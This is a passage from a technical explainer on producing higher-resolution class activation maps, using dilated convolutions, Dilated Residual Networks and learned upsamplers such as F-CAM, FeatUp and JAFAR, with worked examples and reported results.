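A rate of 1 gives an ordinary convolution. With a rate of 2, a 3×3 filter covers 5×5 cells but uses only nine of them. Many papers call this atrous convolution, from the French *trous*, "holes", as *Rethinking Atrous Convolution for Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017) explains. That paper also uses the term "output stride" for the cumulative stride.

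*DeepLab* (2016) doubles the grid of VGG-16 or ResNet-101 without adding weights by setting the last stride to 1 and giving every later convolution a dilation rate of 2. Removing two strides works the same way. In ResNet-50's fourth stage, the first 3×3 convolution keeps a rate of 1 and the others get a rate of 2. In the fifth stage, the first gets a rate of 2 and the others a rate of 4. The receptive field is then 427 pixels wide again, and the grid has 28×28 cells.

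### Dilation computes interleaved copies

Dilating a trained network gives the same values as interleaving its outputs for shifted copies of the photograph. We can see why with a single row of numbers.

Suppose a layer outputs 1, 4, 2, 0, 3, 5, 1 and 2. A stride of 2 keeps every other value, which leaves 1, 2, 3 and 1. If the photograph shifts so that the layer's outputs move by one position, the stride keeps 4, 0, 5 and 2 instead. If the next filter has weights 1 and 2, its first output for the original photograph is 1·1 + 2·2 = 5.

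| Output position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 5 | | 8 | | 5 | |
| Shifted copy | | 4 | | 10 | | 9 |
| No stride, filter dilated | 5 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| No stride, filter not dilated | 9 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 13 | 7 |

The dilated filter gives exactly the interleaved values, while the undilated filter gives something unrelated. To see that this always holds, let $s$ be 0 for the original photograph and 1 for the shifted copy. The stride keeps the values $y_{2n+s}$, so the next layer computes

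$$z^{(s)}_n = \sum_k w_k\, y_{2(n+k)+s} = \sum_k w_k\, y_{(2n+s)+2k}$$

The right-hand side is the dilated convolution with rate 2 at position $2n+s$.

The same argument applies to the later layers. ReLU works on each value separately, so interleaving doesn't affect it. *FastFCN* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a dilated convolution with rate 2 as splitting the row into even and odd positions, applying the ordinary filter to each half, and merging the halves. In a series of such layers, each split after the first undoes the merge before it, so the two halves stay separate until the end.

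In two dimensions, each removed stride gives four interleaved grids. ResNet-50's 28×28 grid therefore consists of sixteen 7×7 grids, for shifts of 0, 8, 16 and 24 pixels in each direction. One is the original grid, so a useful check on the conversion is that the original 49 cells reappear unchanged at every fourth position. *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Shelhamer, Long and Darrell, 2016) calls the slow method, with separate shifted copies of the image, "shift-and-stitch" and shows that it is equivalent to dilation.

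A user can therefore dilate a trained ResNet-50 without retraining it, but at the borders its output does not perfectly match the outputs from shifted copies. Shifting a photograph leaves a strip at its edge that has to be filled, and the early layers process whatever fills it. The dilated network instead pads its later layers with zeros. ResNet-50's receptive fields are wider than the photograph, so this difference can in principle affect any of the new cells, though it should be greatest near the edges.

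The class score also changes. Global average pooling now averages all 784 cells, so the new score is the mean of sixteen scores:

$$S_{\text{dilated}} = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{m=1}^{16} S_m$$

The original score is only one of the sixteen, and the predicted class can change if the others differ from it. But the CAM weights stay the same, and the 49 original cells of the new map still average to the original score. The other cells contain the values the network would have computed on slightly shifted photographs.

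In *Deep Nets with Subsampling Layers Unwittingly Discard Useful Activations at Test-Time*, Yang, Liu and Yeh (2024) recovered some of the values that strides discard in trained networks and used them to improve predictions. Averaging all of them made classification worse, so they trained a small module to choose and weight them for each photograph. In segmentation, which labels every pixel, they weighted the values by the network's confidence instead. With ten sets of values instead of one, the mean IoU of one ResNet-50 model on street scenes rose from 72.35% to 72.56%. The discarded values contain usable information, but apparently little that the kept ones lack. They also recovered values from early strides, so averaging the sixteen grids here may not make results worse in the same way.

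VGG is harder to convert because its fully connected layers require a grid of exactly 7×7 cells. Shelhamer and colleagues point out that such a layer is equivalent to a convolution whose filter covers the whole grid. This filter can also be dilated, and the windows of any later max-pool must be dilated too.

### Sharper or only smoother?

Bilinear interpolation also fills in values between the original cells, so dilation improves on it only if its values are better. Suppose the first row of this table is the network's response to an object, computed every 8 pixels. The second row keeps only every fourth value and interpolates the rest.

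| Position (pixels) | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 40 | 48 | 56 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed every 8 pixels | 1 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Computed every 32 pixels, then interpolated | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.75 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0 |

The computed row peaks at 24 pixels and the interpolated one at 32. The computed peak is narrower, about 23 pixels wide at half height, compared with 36 for the interpolated peak. In this case dilation gives a sharper and better-placed map. If the response had risen and fallen slowly over 100 pixels, the two rows would have been almost the same, and dilation would only have made the map smoother.

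Which case applies depends on how quickly a cell's response changes as its receptive field moves. Some real sharpening is plausible, even though neighbouring receptive fields in the dilated ResNet-50 share 419 of their 427 columns. The pixels near the centre of the field count most, and the keypoint experiments by Long and colleagues found responses that peaked more sharply than the cell spacing of an AlexNet-like classifier.

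Even with closer sampling, dilated filters cannot use finer information than their original design allows, as Shelhamer and colleagues note. If each cell already blends two neighbouring objects into one response, the denser map will show that blend in more places without separating the objects. Subtracting the enlarged 7×7 map from the enlarged 28×28 map shows what dilation has added for a given photograph.

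### Dilated Residual Networks

A network trained with dilation from the start can adapt its weights to the finer grid. Yu and colleagues built such networks in 2017 and called them Dilated Residual Networks (DRNs). The simplest version, DRN-A, is a ResNet with the last two strides removed and the later filters dilated as described above. It has the same number of layers and weights as the ResNet, and its final grid has 28×28 cells for a 224-pixel image.

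Dilated residual networks (DRNs) trained on ImageNet can produce localisation maps without further training. To make the maps, they skip global average pooling and apply the final linear layer and a softmax to each cell separately, which gives each cell a probability for every class. The map shows which class dominates at each location, but the probabilities don't add up to the class score as CAM's values do.

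The table shows their results. The classification error is for predictions averaged over ten crops of each photograph, which the localisation test also used. The last column is again calculated from the other two. DRN-C is a later version, described below.

| Network | Classification error | Localisation error | Wrong boxes among correctly classified photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 28.2% | 61.5% | 46% |
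| DRN-A-18 | 25.8% | 54.6% | 39% |
| ResNet-34 | 24.8% | 58.7% | 45% |
| DRN-A-34 | 22.6% | 55.5% | 42% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.2% | 55.7% | 43% |
| DRN-A-50 | 21.3% | 54.0% | 42% |
| DRN-C-26 | 22.9% | 52.3% | 38% |
| DRN-C-42 | 21.2% | 50.7% | 37% |

Localisation error fell by 6.9 percentage points for ResNet-18 and 1.7 points for ResNet-50. Without the improvement in classification, the better boxes would have lowered it by about 5.4 and 1.2 points respectively. Better classification therefore explains roughly a quarter of the gain, and most of the rest comes from the maps. The boxes improved much less for ResNet-50 than for ResNet-18, although the number of cells grew by the same factor of 16.

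The way Yu and colleagues drew the boxes may have favoured the finer grid. Their box is the smallest rectangle that contains every cell where the predicted class has the highest response and that response exceeds a threshold. As the formula is written, its edges can fall only every 32 pixels on a 7×7 grid and every 8 pixels on a 28×28 grid. Enlarging the ResNet maps by interpolation before drawing the boxes might have narrowed the gap.

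Tagaris, Sdraka and Stafylopatis write in *High-Resolution Class Activation Mapping* that a fine grid before global average pooling significantly reduces accuracy because averaging then loses more information, but they give no figures. The DRNs' improved classification shows that this is not true in general. Zhou and colleagues probably lost accuracy from removing layers rather than from the finer grid. The ConvNeXt with a constant 14×14 grid was less accurate than the standard design at similar computation, whereas a DRN uses much more computation than its ResNet. A fine grid seems to help if the network is given more computation.

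Yu and colleagues attribute the gain to small and thin objects, such as a tripod, whose signal is less likely to disappear on a finer grid. This is plausible, but they did not report accuracy by object size.

### A simpler test of one stride

More recently, Kang, Cha and Lee (2024), in *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization Using Adversarial Erasing and Pseudo Label*, used MobileNetV1, a small classifier, on photographs of 200 bird species. They changed only the stride of the backbone's last layer, from 2 to 1, and retrained. No backbone layer comes after that layer, so none needed dilation.

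| Grid | Box correct, class given | Box and class correct | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14×14 | 92.13% | 67.40% | 49.79% |
| 28×28 | 93.03% | 71.28% | 56.08% |

The share of correct boxes rose by only 0.9 percentage points, while mean IoU rose by 6.3. Most boxes already passed the usual threshold of 0.5, so most of the improvement did not affect the share of correct boxes. The gain of 3.9 points in the middle column must come mainly from better classification, since the boxes alone could not have raised the score that much.

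This is stronger evidence for the effect of the grid than the GoogLeNet comparison, because Kang and colleagues neither added nor removed layers. However, their maps come from a separate part of the network trained to cover the whole bird, so the result is about localisation, not explaining a classification.

### Gridding artefacts

Dilated networks often produce maps with a regular pattern of dots or squares, called gridding. If a feature map has a single active cell, a 3×3 filter with a dilation rate of 2 spreads it to nine cells with gaps between them. More generally, gridding appears when a feature map contains detail finer than the spacing of the filter's weights.

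*Smoothed Dilated Convolutions for Improved Dense Prediction* (Wang and Ji, 2018) points out that neighbouring outputs of a dilated layer depend on completely separate sets of inputs. In the worked example, the even positions gave 5, 8 and 5 and the odd ones gave 4, 10 and 9. The merged row jumps up and down because the filter never combines values from the two groups. The groups stay separate through successive layers with rates of 2 and 4, because both rates are even.

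Yu and colleagues removed the gridding pattern in two steps. In DRN-B, they replaced ResNet's early max-pool with convolutional layers, because the max-pool produced strong, rapidly varying values that made the gridding worse. They also added layers at the end, with dilation rate 2 and then 1, so that neighbouring cells could mix again. Some of the pattern remained because ResNet's shortcut connections carried it past those final layers, so in DRN-C they removed the shortcuts from them.

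These changes also made the network larger, from 11.7 million weights in DRN-A-18 to 21.1 million in DRN-C-26. DRN-A-34 is a fairer comparison, with 21.8 million weights and nearly the same classification error as DRN-C-26. DRN-C-26 has a localisation error of 52.3%, compared with 55.5% for DRN-A-34, so removing the pattern seems to help. But most of DRN-C-26's advantage over DRN-A-18 comes from better classification, because among correctly classified photographs it gets 38% of boxes wrong, compared with 39% for DRN-A-18.

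Wang and Ji describe another remedy, which gives successive layers dilation rates of 1, 2 and 3 instead of 2, 2 and 2. Because 1, 2 and 3 have no common factor, the groups mix. Their own method leaves the rates unchanged and adds a small smoothing filter before each dilated layer, with nine weights for a rate of 2 and 49 for a rate of 4. All channels share the same filter, so it adds few weights to the network.

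All these remedies need training. For a trained network converted without further training, a user can average each block of 4×4 neighbouring cells, which contains one cell from each of the sixteen grids. This removes the regular pattern but blurs the map over 32 pixels, which loses much of the sharpness that dilation might have added.

### Memory, computation and retraining

Dilation uses more memory, because each doubling of the grid's height and width quadruples the memory a feature map needs. The table shows the effect for ResNet-50 on one 224-pixel photograph, in the version that has the stride in its 3×3 convolutions. The memory figure covers only the last layer's output, at four bytes per value.

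| Strides removed | Grid | Last layer's output | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7×7 | 0.4 MB | 4.1 billion |
| Last one | 14×14 | 1.6 MB | 6.2 billion |
| Last two | 28×28 | 6.4 MB | 19.1 billion |

This is practical for a single heatmap. Dilation also takes far less computation than processing the equivalent shifted copies, because it computes the early layers only once. A 14×14 grid takes about 1.5 times the original network's computation with dilation, compared with four times with four copies. A 28×28 grid takes about 4.7 times with dilation, compared with 16 times with sixteen copies.

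The extra computation and memory are a bigger problem in training, where the network must keep its feature maps for the backward pass and process millions of photographs. The problem is worse for deeper networks because most of their layers are in the late stages. In ResNet-101, Wu and colleagues count 69 convolutional layers that need four times the computation and memory after dilation, and nine that need 16 times as much.

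Like the networks that Zhou and colleagues retrained for CAM, a DRN is a new network, so its map doesn't explain the original ResNet. Dilation without retraining avoids this problem, apart from the border and averaging effects. A DRN is a reasonable option for someone still choosing a classifier, since its CAM has 28×28 cells and breaks down the DRN's score exactly.

### What researchers use in 2025 and 2026

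Weakly supervised localisation, which predicts boxes, and weakly supervised segmentation, which labels pixels, both depend heavily on finer maps. In both fields, the training images usually have only class labels. The usual segmentation procedure, which *SSR* (2025) summarises, trains a classifier to produce class activation maps, refines the maps, and uses them as labels to train a segmentation network.

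Dilated ResNets were once a common choice for the initial maps. *Learning Pixel-level Semantic Affinity with Image-level Supervision for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2018) describes a 38-layer ResNet with dilation in its late stages and cells 8 pixels apart. Ordinary segmentation still uses the technique. *ATV-Net* (2026), for example, removes the last two strides from a ResNet-101 because small objects and boundaries can disappear on a coarser grid. VGG-16 with CAM is also still used as a localisation baseline, for example in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026).

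The leading weakly supervised methods now mostly use vision transformers. *TriLite* (Sabaghi and Oramas, 2026) uses a small, frozen transformer with 14-pixel patches, pretrained on 142 million unlabelled images, and adds a small localisation module that sorts the patches into foreground, background and ambiguous. When the class is given, 77.9% of TriLite's boxes on ImageNet are correct, compared with 59.0% for CAM on VGG-16.

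A finer grid can't explain this progress, since 14-pixel patches are more widely spaced than the 8-pixel cells of a dilated ResNet. Sabaghi and Oramas also tested two transformers with the same architecture and 16-pixel patches. The one trained without class labels reached 73.2%, compared with 71.7% for the one trained with them. Changing how a network is trained can therefore improve localisation without adding cells.

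These maps are better at finding objects but often no longer explain a classification. TriLite classifies with a separate linear layer on the class token, and its localisation map is the same whichever class the user asks about. *DiCLIP* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and compares each patch with the name of a class. It then improves CLIP's features with attention maps from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. On PASCAL VOC, segmentation based on CLIP alone had a mean IoU of 12.1%, and adding the attention maps raised it to 72.2%. Most of this localisation depends on Stable Diffusion, so a sharp outline in the map is weak evidence about how CLIP recognised the object.

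## Learned upsampling of features and maps

Bilinear interpolation enlarges every map by the same rule. Between a cell with the value 1 and a cell with the value 0, the enlarged map fades evenly, regardless of where the cat's edge lies in the photograph. Learned upsampling replaces this rule with a trained one that also uses the photograph or early-layer features to determine which pixels get high values, so the resulting maps often follow the cat's outline closely.

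The coarse map alone can't determine that outline. Suppose a cell covers four pixels and has the value 0.5. The rows 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1 both average to 0.5, so an upsampler needs other information to choose between them. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) shows the same limit for enlarging small images. In one example, a building in good condition and a damaged one look almost the same in the small image, so no decoder can tell from it which is right. In another, removing a group of houses clearly changes the small image, so any decoder whose output agrees with that image will get this part roughly right.

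Most learned upsamplers use the input image to fill in the detail that low-resolution features and maps lack. A photograph of a cat, for example, shows where the cat ends but not which part of it raised the class score.

### F-CAM: a decoder on top of the classifier

*F-CAM* (Belharbi, Sarraf and colleagues, 2021) attaches a decoder to a trained classifier. The decoder enlarges the last feature maps step by step to the size of the photograph, also using the finer feature maps from the backbone's earlier layers. For each pixel it outputs a foreground value and a background value, which add up to 1. The classifier stays frozen while the decoder trains, so the classifier's predictions stay the same.

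They have no object outlines to train on, only class labels, so they use three substitutes.

- **Sampled pixels.** They enlarge the ordinary class activation map for the photograph's true class. Pixels above an automatic threshold count as probable foreground, and a fixed share of the lowest pixels counts as probable background. Each training step picks one random pixel from each group and trains the decoder to label it correctly. Many of these labels are wrong, and picking so few at a time keeps the decoder from simply copying the blob.
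- **Colour.** A penalty applies when nearby pixels of similar colour get different labels.
- **Size.** A constraint pushes both the foreground and the background to be large, so that they compete for pixels.

The colour penalty is

$$R = \sum_{t}\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\, S^t_i\,(1 - S^t_j)$$

where $S^t_i$ is the value of pixel $i$ for label $t$ (foreground or background), and $W_{ij}$ is large if pixels $i$ and $j$ are close together and similar in colour. Take two such pixels with $W_{ij} = 1$. If their foreground values are 0.9 and 0.1, the pair adds 1.64 to the penalty. If both values are 0.9, it adds only 0.36.

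The table shows the effect of each signal, averaged over three backbones. The first results column is the share of correct boxes on photographs of 200 bird species. The second is a pixel-by-pixel score on OpenImages, a more varied collection with object masks.

| Training signals | Birds, correct boxes | OpenImages, pixel score |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary CAM) | 63.9% | 57.5% |
| Sampled pixels | 79.8% | 64.1% |
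| Sampled pixels and size | 80.0% | 63.1% |
| Sampled pixels and colour | 83.2% | 67.3% |
| All three | 86.5% | 70.6% |

These are large gains, especially since the ordinary maps already had 28×28 cells. On the birds, a fixed blob in the middle of every photograph gets 59.7%. Most of the improvement on the birds comes from the sampled pixels, whose labels come from the classifier's own maps. The decoder can be more accurate than those maps because it trains on thousands of photographs. A map may miss the tail in one photograph and include it in another, but the marked areas all show birds. The decoder therefore probably learns what birds look like, which is useful for drawing boxes but does little to explain a particular classification.

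The VGG-16 that Belharbi and colleagues used with Grad-CAM named the right species in only 24.8% of the test photographs, partly because they had selected it for localisation. But with the decoder, 87.5% of its boxes were correct.

F-CAM also produces a single foreground map for all classes, so a user who asks why the network chose "crow" and not "raven" gets the same map for both. When the coarse map misses the object, the decoder learns from wrong labels and can then mark the wrong thing, as Belharbi and colleagues show with example photographs.

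### FeatUp: finer features from slightly changed photographs

Another approach is to enlarge the feature maps and only then compute the class map. Fu, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *FeatUp*, make several copies of a photograph with small shifts, zooms and flips, and compute the network's coarse features for each copy. They then look for one fine feature map $F$ that explains all of them. Leaving out a weighting for uncertainty, they minimise

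$$\sum_{t} \lVert f(t(x)) - D(t(F)) \rVert^2$$

where $f(t(x))$ is the coarse feature map for the changed photograph $t(x)$, and $D$ is a learned step that reduces the fine map to the coarse grid. Augmented Grad-CAM follows the same reasoning, but it merges finished heatmaps where FeatUp merges features.

FeatUp has a fast version and a slow one. The fast version is a trained filter that works on any photograph. It computes each fine value as a weighted average of nearby coarse features, giving more weight to positions that are close and look similar in the photograph. The slow version fits a small network to a single photograph to predict each pixel's features from its position and colour.

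Like the shifted copies described earlier, the changed copies can provide real information about positions between the cells. The image's colours are a second source of detail, and Fu and colleagues found that including them made the slow version's features much sharper. They accurately write that FeatUp recovers "lost spatial information from the high-res input image". This calls for caution when the result serves as an explanation, because some of the detail may come from the image's colours rather than the network's features.

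Fu and colleagues tested class maps from a small vision transformer, enlarging its features from 14×14 to 224×224. They kept the highest-ranked half of the pixels, blurred the rest and measured the Average Drop on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. It fell from 10.24% with bilinear interpolation to 9.83% with the fast version and 8.84% with the slow one. Every map kept the same area, which makes the comparison fairer, but the gains are small, and keeping half the image is a very coarse test of outlines.

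### JAFAR: each pixel chooses among the cells

Couairon and colleagues use attention for the same task in JAFAR. Their method computes a query for each pixel, a short list of numbers that describes the photograph at that point. It also computes a key for each coarse cell from a reduced version of the photograph, and adjusts the key using the network's features in that cell. The better the query $q_p$ of pixel $p$ matches the key $k_j$ of cell $j$, the more the pixel takes from that cell:

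$$a_{pj} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_p \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \hat{F}_p = \sum_j a_{pj} F_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the lists, $F_j$ is the feature vector of cell $j$, and the weights $a_{pj}$ of each pixel add up to 1.

Suppose there are only two cells, one on a cat with the map value 1 and one on the grass with the value 0. Bilinear interpolation gives a pixel halfway between them the value 0.5. In JAFAR, if that pixel shows fur and scores 2 against the cat cell's key and 0 against the grass cell's, the cells get weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and the pixel's value is 0.88. A neighbouring pixel that shows grass, with the scores reversed, gets 0.12, so the map has a sharp edge between the two pixels.

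What does this edge add to the explanation? For given channel weights $w^c_k$, the class map of the enlarged features is

$$\hat{M}^c_p = \sum_k w^c_k \sum_j a_{pj} F^k_j = \sum_j a_{pj} \sum_k w^c_k F^k_j = \sum_j a_{pj} M^c_j$$

Enlarging the features first therefore gives the same result as enlarging the coarse class map with the same weights $a_{pj}$. Each of the 50,176 pixel values is a weighted average of the same 196 cell values, so no pixel can exceed the highest cell. The weights don't depend on the class, so all the class-specific information comes from the 14×14 map, and JAFAR only distributes it across the pixels. The fast version of FeatUp has the same limit because it also takes weighted averages.

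The attention covers the whole image, so a pixel can take part of its value from a distant cell that looks similar. Couairon and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the features of vision transformers are often slightly out of place. In an explanation, this attention could also move evidence from one object to another that resembles it.

JAFAR's training gives some reason to trust the distribution. Couairon and colleagues shrink a photograph by a random factor between 2 and 4 and run both sizes through the frozen network. They train JAFAR to predict the larger version's features from the smaller version's features and the larger photograph. JAFAR therefore learns which edges in a photograph the network's features tend to follow. But for a network with 16-pixel patches, the training targets have only 28×28 cells, while the class maps need a 16-fold enlargement, so JAFAR extrapolates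 the finest detail. *RaysUp* (2026) describes nearly the same training, and *AnyUp* (2025) presents an upsampler that works with new networks without retraining.

Couairon and colleagues computed Grad-CAM maps for the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on 2,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and enlarged the features from 14×14 to 224×224 in several ways. All values are percentages.

| Source of the finer map | Average Drop (lower is better) | Coherency (higher is better) | Complexity (lower is better) | ADCC (higher is better) |
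|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear interpolation | 19.0 | 88.8 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Enlarged photograph | 48.8 | 67.9 | 38.0 | 59.5 |
| More closely spaced patches | 19.8 | 85.9 | 54.2 | 65.3 |
| FeatUp, fast version | 15.3 | 91.6 | 58.2 | 64.3 |
| JAFAR | 17.4 | 91.4 | 44.1 | 73.3 |

JAFAR's lead in ADCC comes almost entirely from Complexity, which Couairon and colleagues define by the number of nonzero pixels. If JAFAR had the same Complexity as bilinear interpolation, its ADCC would be 62.5, compared with 61.7 for interpolation.

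The Average Drop is better evidence. The test keeps only pixels with a positive value, so the network receives less of the photograph with JAFAR than with bilinear interpolation. This would normally increase the drop, but the drop fell slightly, so JAFAR's maps select pixels that are more useful to the network. However, the result doesn't show that the outline matches the evidence the network originally used, because a complete object on a dark background is easy to classify even if the network originally relied on only part of it.

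### Region-CAM: one value for each region

Region-CAM averages summed gradients over clusters of similar features, because Cai and Abhayaratne hypothesise that all points in such a cluster should have the same activation. They use ten clusters per layer and repeat the averaging from a late layer to the earliest one, whose clusters follow the edges in the photograph most closely.

On the PASCAL VOC training images, Region-CAM's mean IoU exceeds CAM's by 13.6 percentage points, of which the summed gradients account for 7.6 and the averaging for 6.0. The averaging made a bigger difference on ImageNet with VGG-16, where it raised box accuracy from 43.1%, slightly below Grad-CAM's 43.6%, to 51.7%. All of the advantage over Grad-CAM in this test therefore comes from the clusters, which are the same for every class.

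The averaging removes noise from VGG's scattered gradients, but it also removes any real difference within a cluster. If a network's prediction depends on a cat's left ear but not the right one, and both ears are in the same cluster, they get the same value. The clustering formula compares features regardless of distance, so this can happen even between two cats at opposite ends of the picture.

Cai and Abhayaratne also tested whether the classifier relies on the marked regions. They covered every pixel above 85% of each map's maximum and measured VGG-16's accuracy, which fell from 70.0% on the full photographs to 57.2% with Region-CAM, 62.5% with Grad-CAM and 68.5% with LayerCAM. However, the covered areas differed in size. Region-CAM gives whole clusters the same value, so many pixels can exceed the threshold together, while LayerCAM has isolated peaks. Covering more of an object lowers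 accuracy more, so a fair comparison would cover the same number of pixels for each map.

### HR-CAM: new weights over several layers

*HR-CAM* (Shinde, Chougule and colleagues, 2019) produces finer maps for medical images without using the input image to guide the upsampling. It takes feature maps from several depths of a trained network and enlarges them all to the image size by bilinear interpolation. It then averages each map over the whole image and trains a new linear layer on the averages, keeping the convolutional layers frozen. The class map is the sum of all the enlarged feature maps, each multiplied by its weight in the new layer.

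This applies CAM's exchange of sums to several layers at once, so the map breaks down the new class score exactly. Methods that combine layers without training do not guarantee this. In HR-CAM, the score itself gives each channel a single weight, so an edge counts equally wherever it appears.

But the guarantee applies to the new classifier, not the original network. On brain scans for Parkinson's disease, the original ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 76.2% and the new classifier 78.3%. On scans of two kinds of tumour, the figures were 64.6% and 67.5%.

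Shinde and colleagues also tested the maps on artificial images to which they had added abnormalities, so they knew every affected pixel. The table shows averages over thresholds from 10% to 90% of the maximum.

| | CAM | Grad-CAM | HR-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of abnormal pixels marked | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Share of marked pixels that are abnormal | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

HR-CAM did better on both measures, and a photograph-guided outline can't explain the improvement. However, about 85% of the pixels it marked were outside the abnormality. On the Parkinson's scans, it showed the left and right halves of the affected brain region separately, while CAM and Grad-CAM merged them.

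### When the classifier uses only half of the object

A hypothetical classifier recognises a red bird by its head alone. The head and body are the same colour. In a row of eight pixels, the bird covers pixels 2 to 7, and each cell of the coarse map covers two pixels.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | sky | head | head | head | body | body | body | sky |
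| Evidence the classifier used | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coarse map | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over each colour region | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Decoder that has learned to mark birds | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The decoder's map has the sharpest edges and would get a perfect localisation score, but it is the most misleading because it highlights the body, which the classifier ignored. The blurry coarse map shows more accurately what the classifier used. F-CAM's colour and size signals directly encourage filling in the whole object, as does Region-CAM's averaging. JAFAR and FeatUp are less prone to this because they also use the network's features. If those features distinguish a head from a body, the upsampler can keep the head's activation from spreading to the body.

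Averaging the fine map back to the coarse grid reveals the error. The decoder's map gives 0.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, while the original cells are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. FeatUp's training includes a similar check on the features, which is a good reason to prefer it to F-CAM for explanations. But the check can't detect errors that leave a cell's average unchanged. If pixel 3 contributed 2 and pixel 4 contributed nothing, the second cell would still average 1, so a map that gave both pixels 1 would pass.

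The detail a decoder adds inside a cell may still be real. The keypoint experiments described earlier showed that the channels of one cell can encode a position more finely than the grid does. CAM's weighted sum discards this information, but a decoder that reads all the channels could recover it. The photograph can also be a legitimate source of detail. If the network did rely on the whole ear, the ear's edges in the photograph show exactly where that evidence ends.

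However, the class score may not depend on the positions stored in the features, and training a decoder on object outlines, colours or features provides no information about whether the score depends on them.

Two experiments could show whether the fine detail in an upsampled map comes from the guiding photograph or from the coarse features. The simpler one keeps the features fixed and shifts the photograph by a few pixels. If the outline in the map moves with it, the outline came from the photograph. The other experiment replaces the photograph with a plain grey image. If the map still places the evidence correctly within a cell, the features must contain its position.

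The other experiment needs a classifier whose evidence is known, such as one trained on coloured shapes that differ between classes only in their left half. Covering the right half should leave the class score unchanged, confirming that the classifier does not use it. An upsampler that shows the classifier's evidence should then mark only the left half, while one that follows the image will mark the whole shape. Belharbi, Fu, Couairon, Cai and their colleagues report localisation, segmentation and masking scores for their photograph-guided or region-based methods, but a map of the whole shape could do well on all of these.
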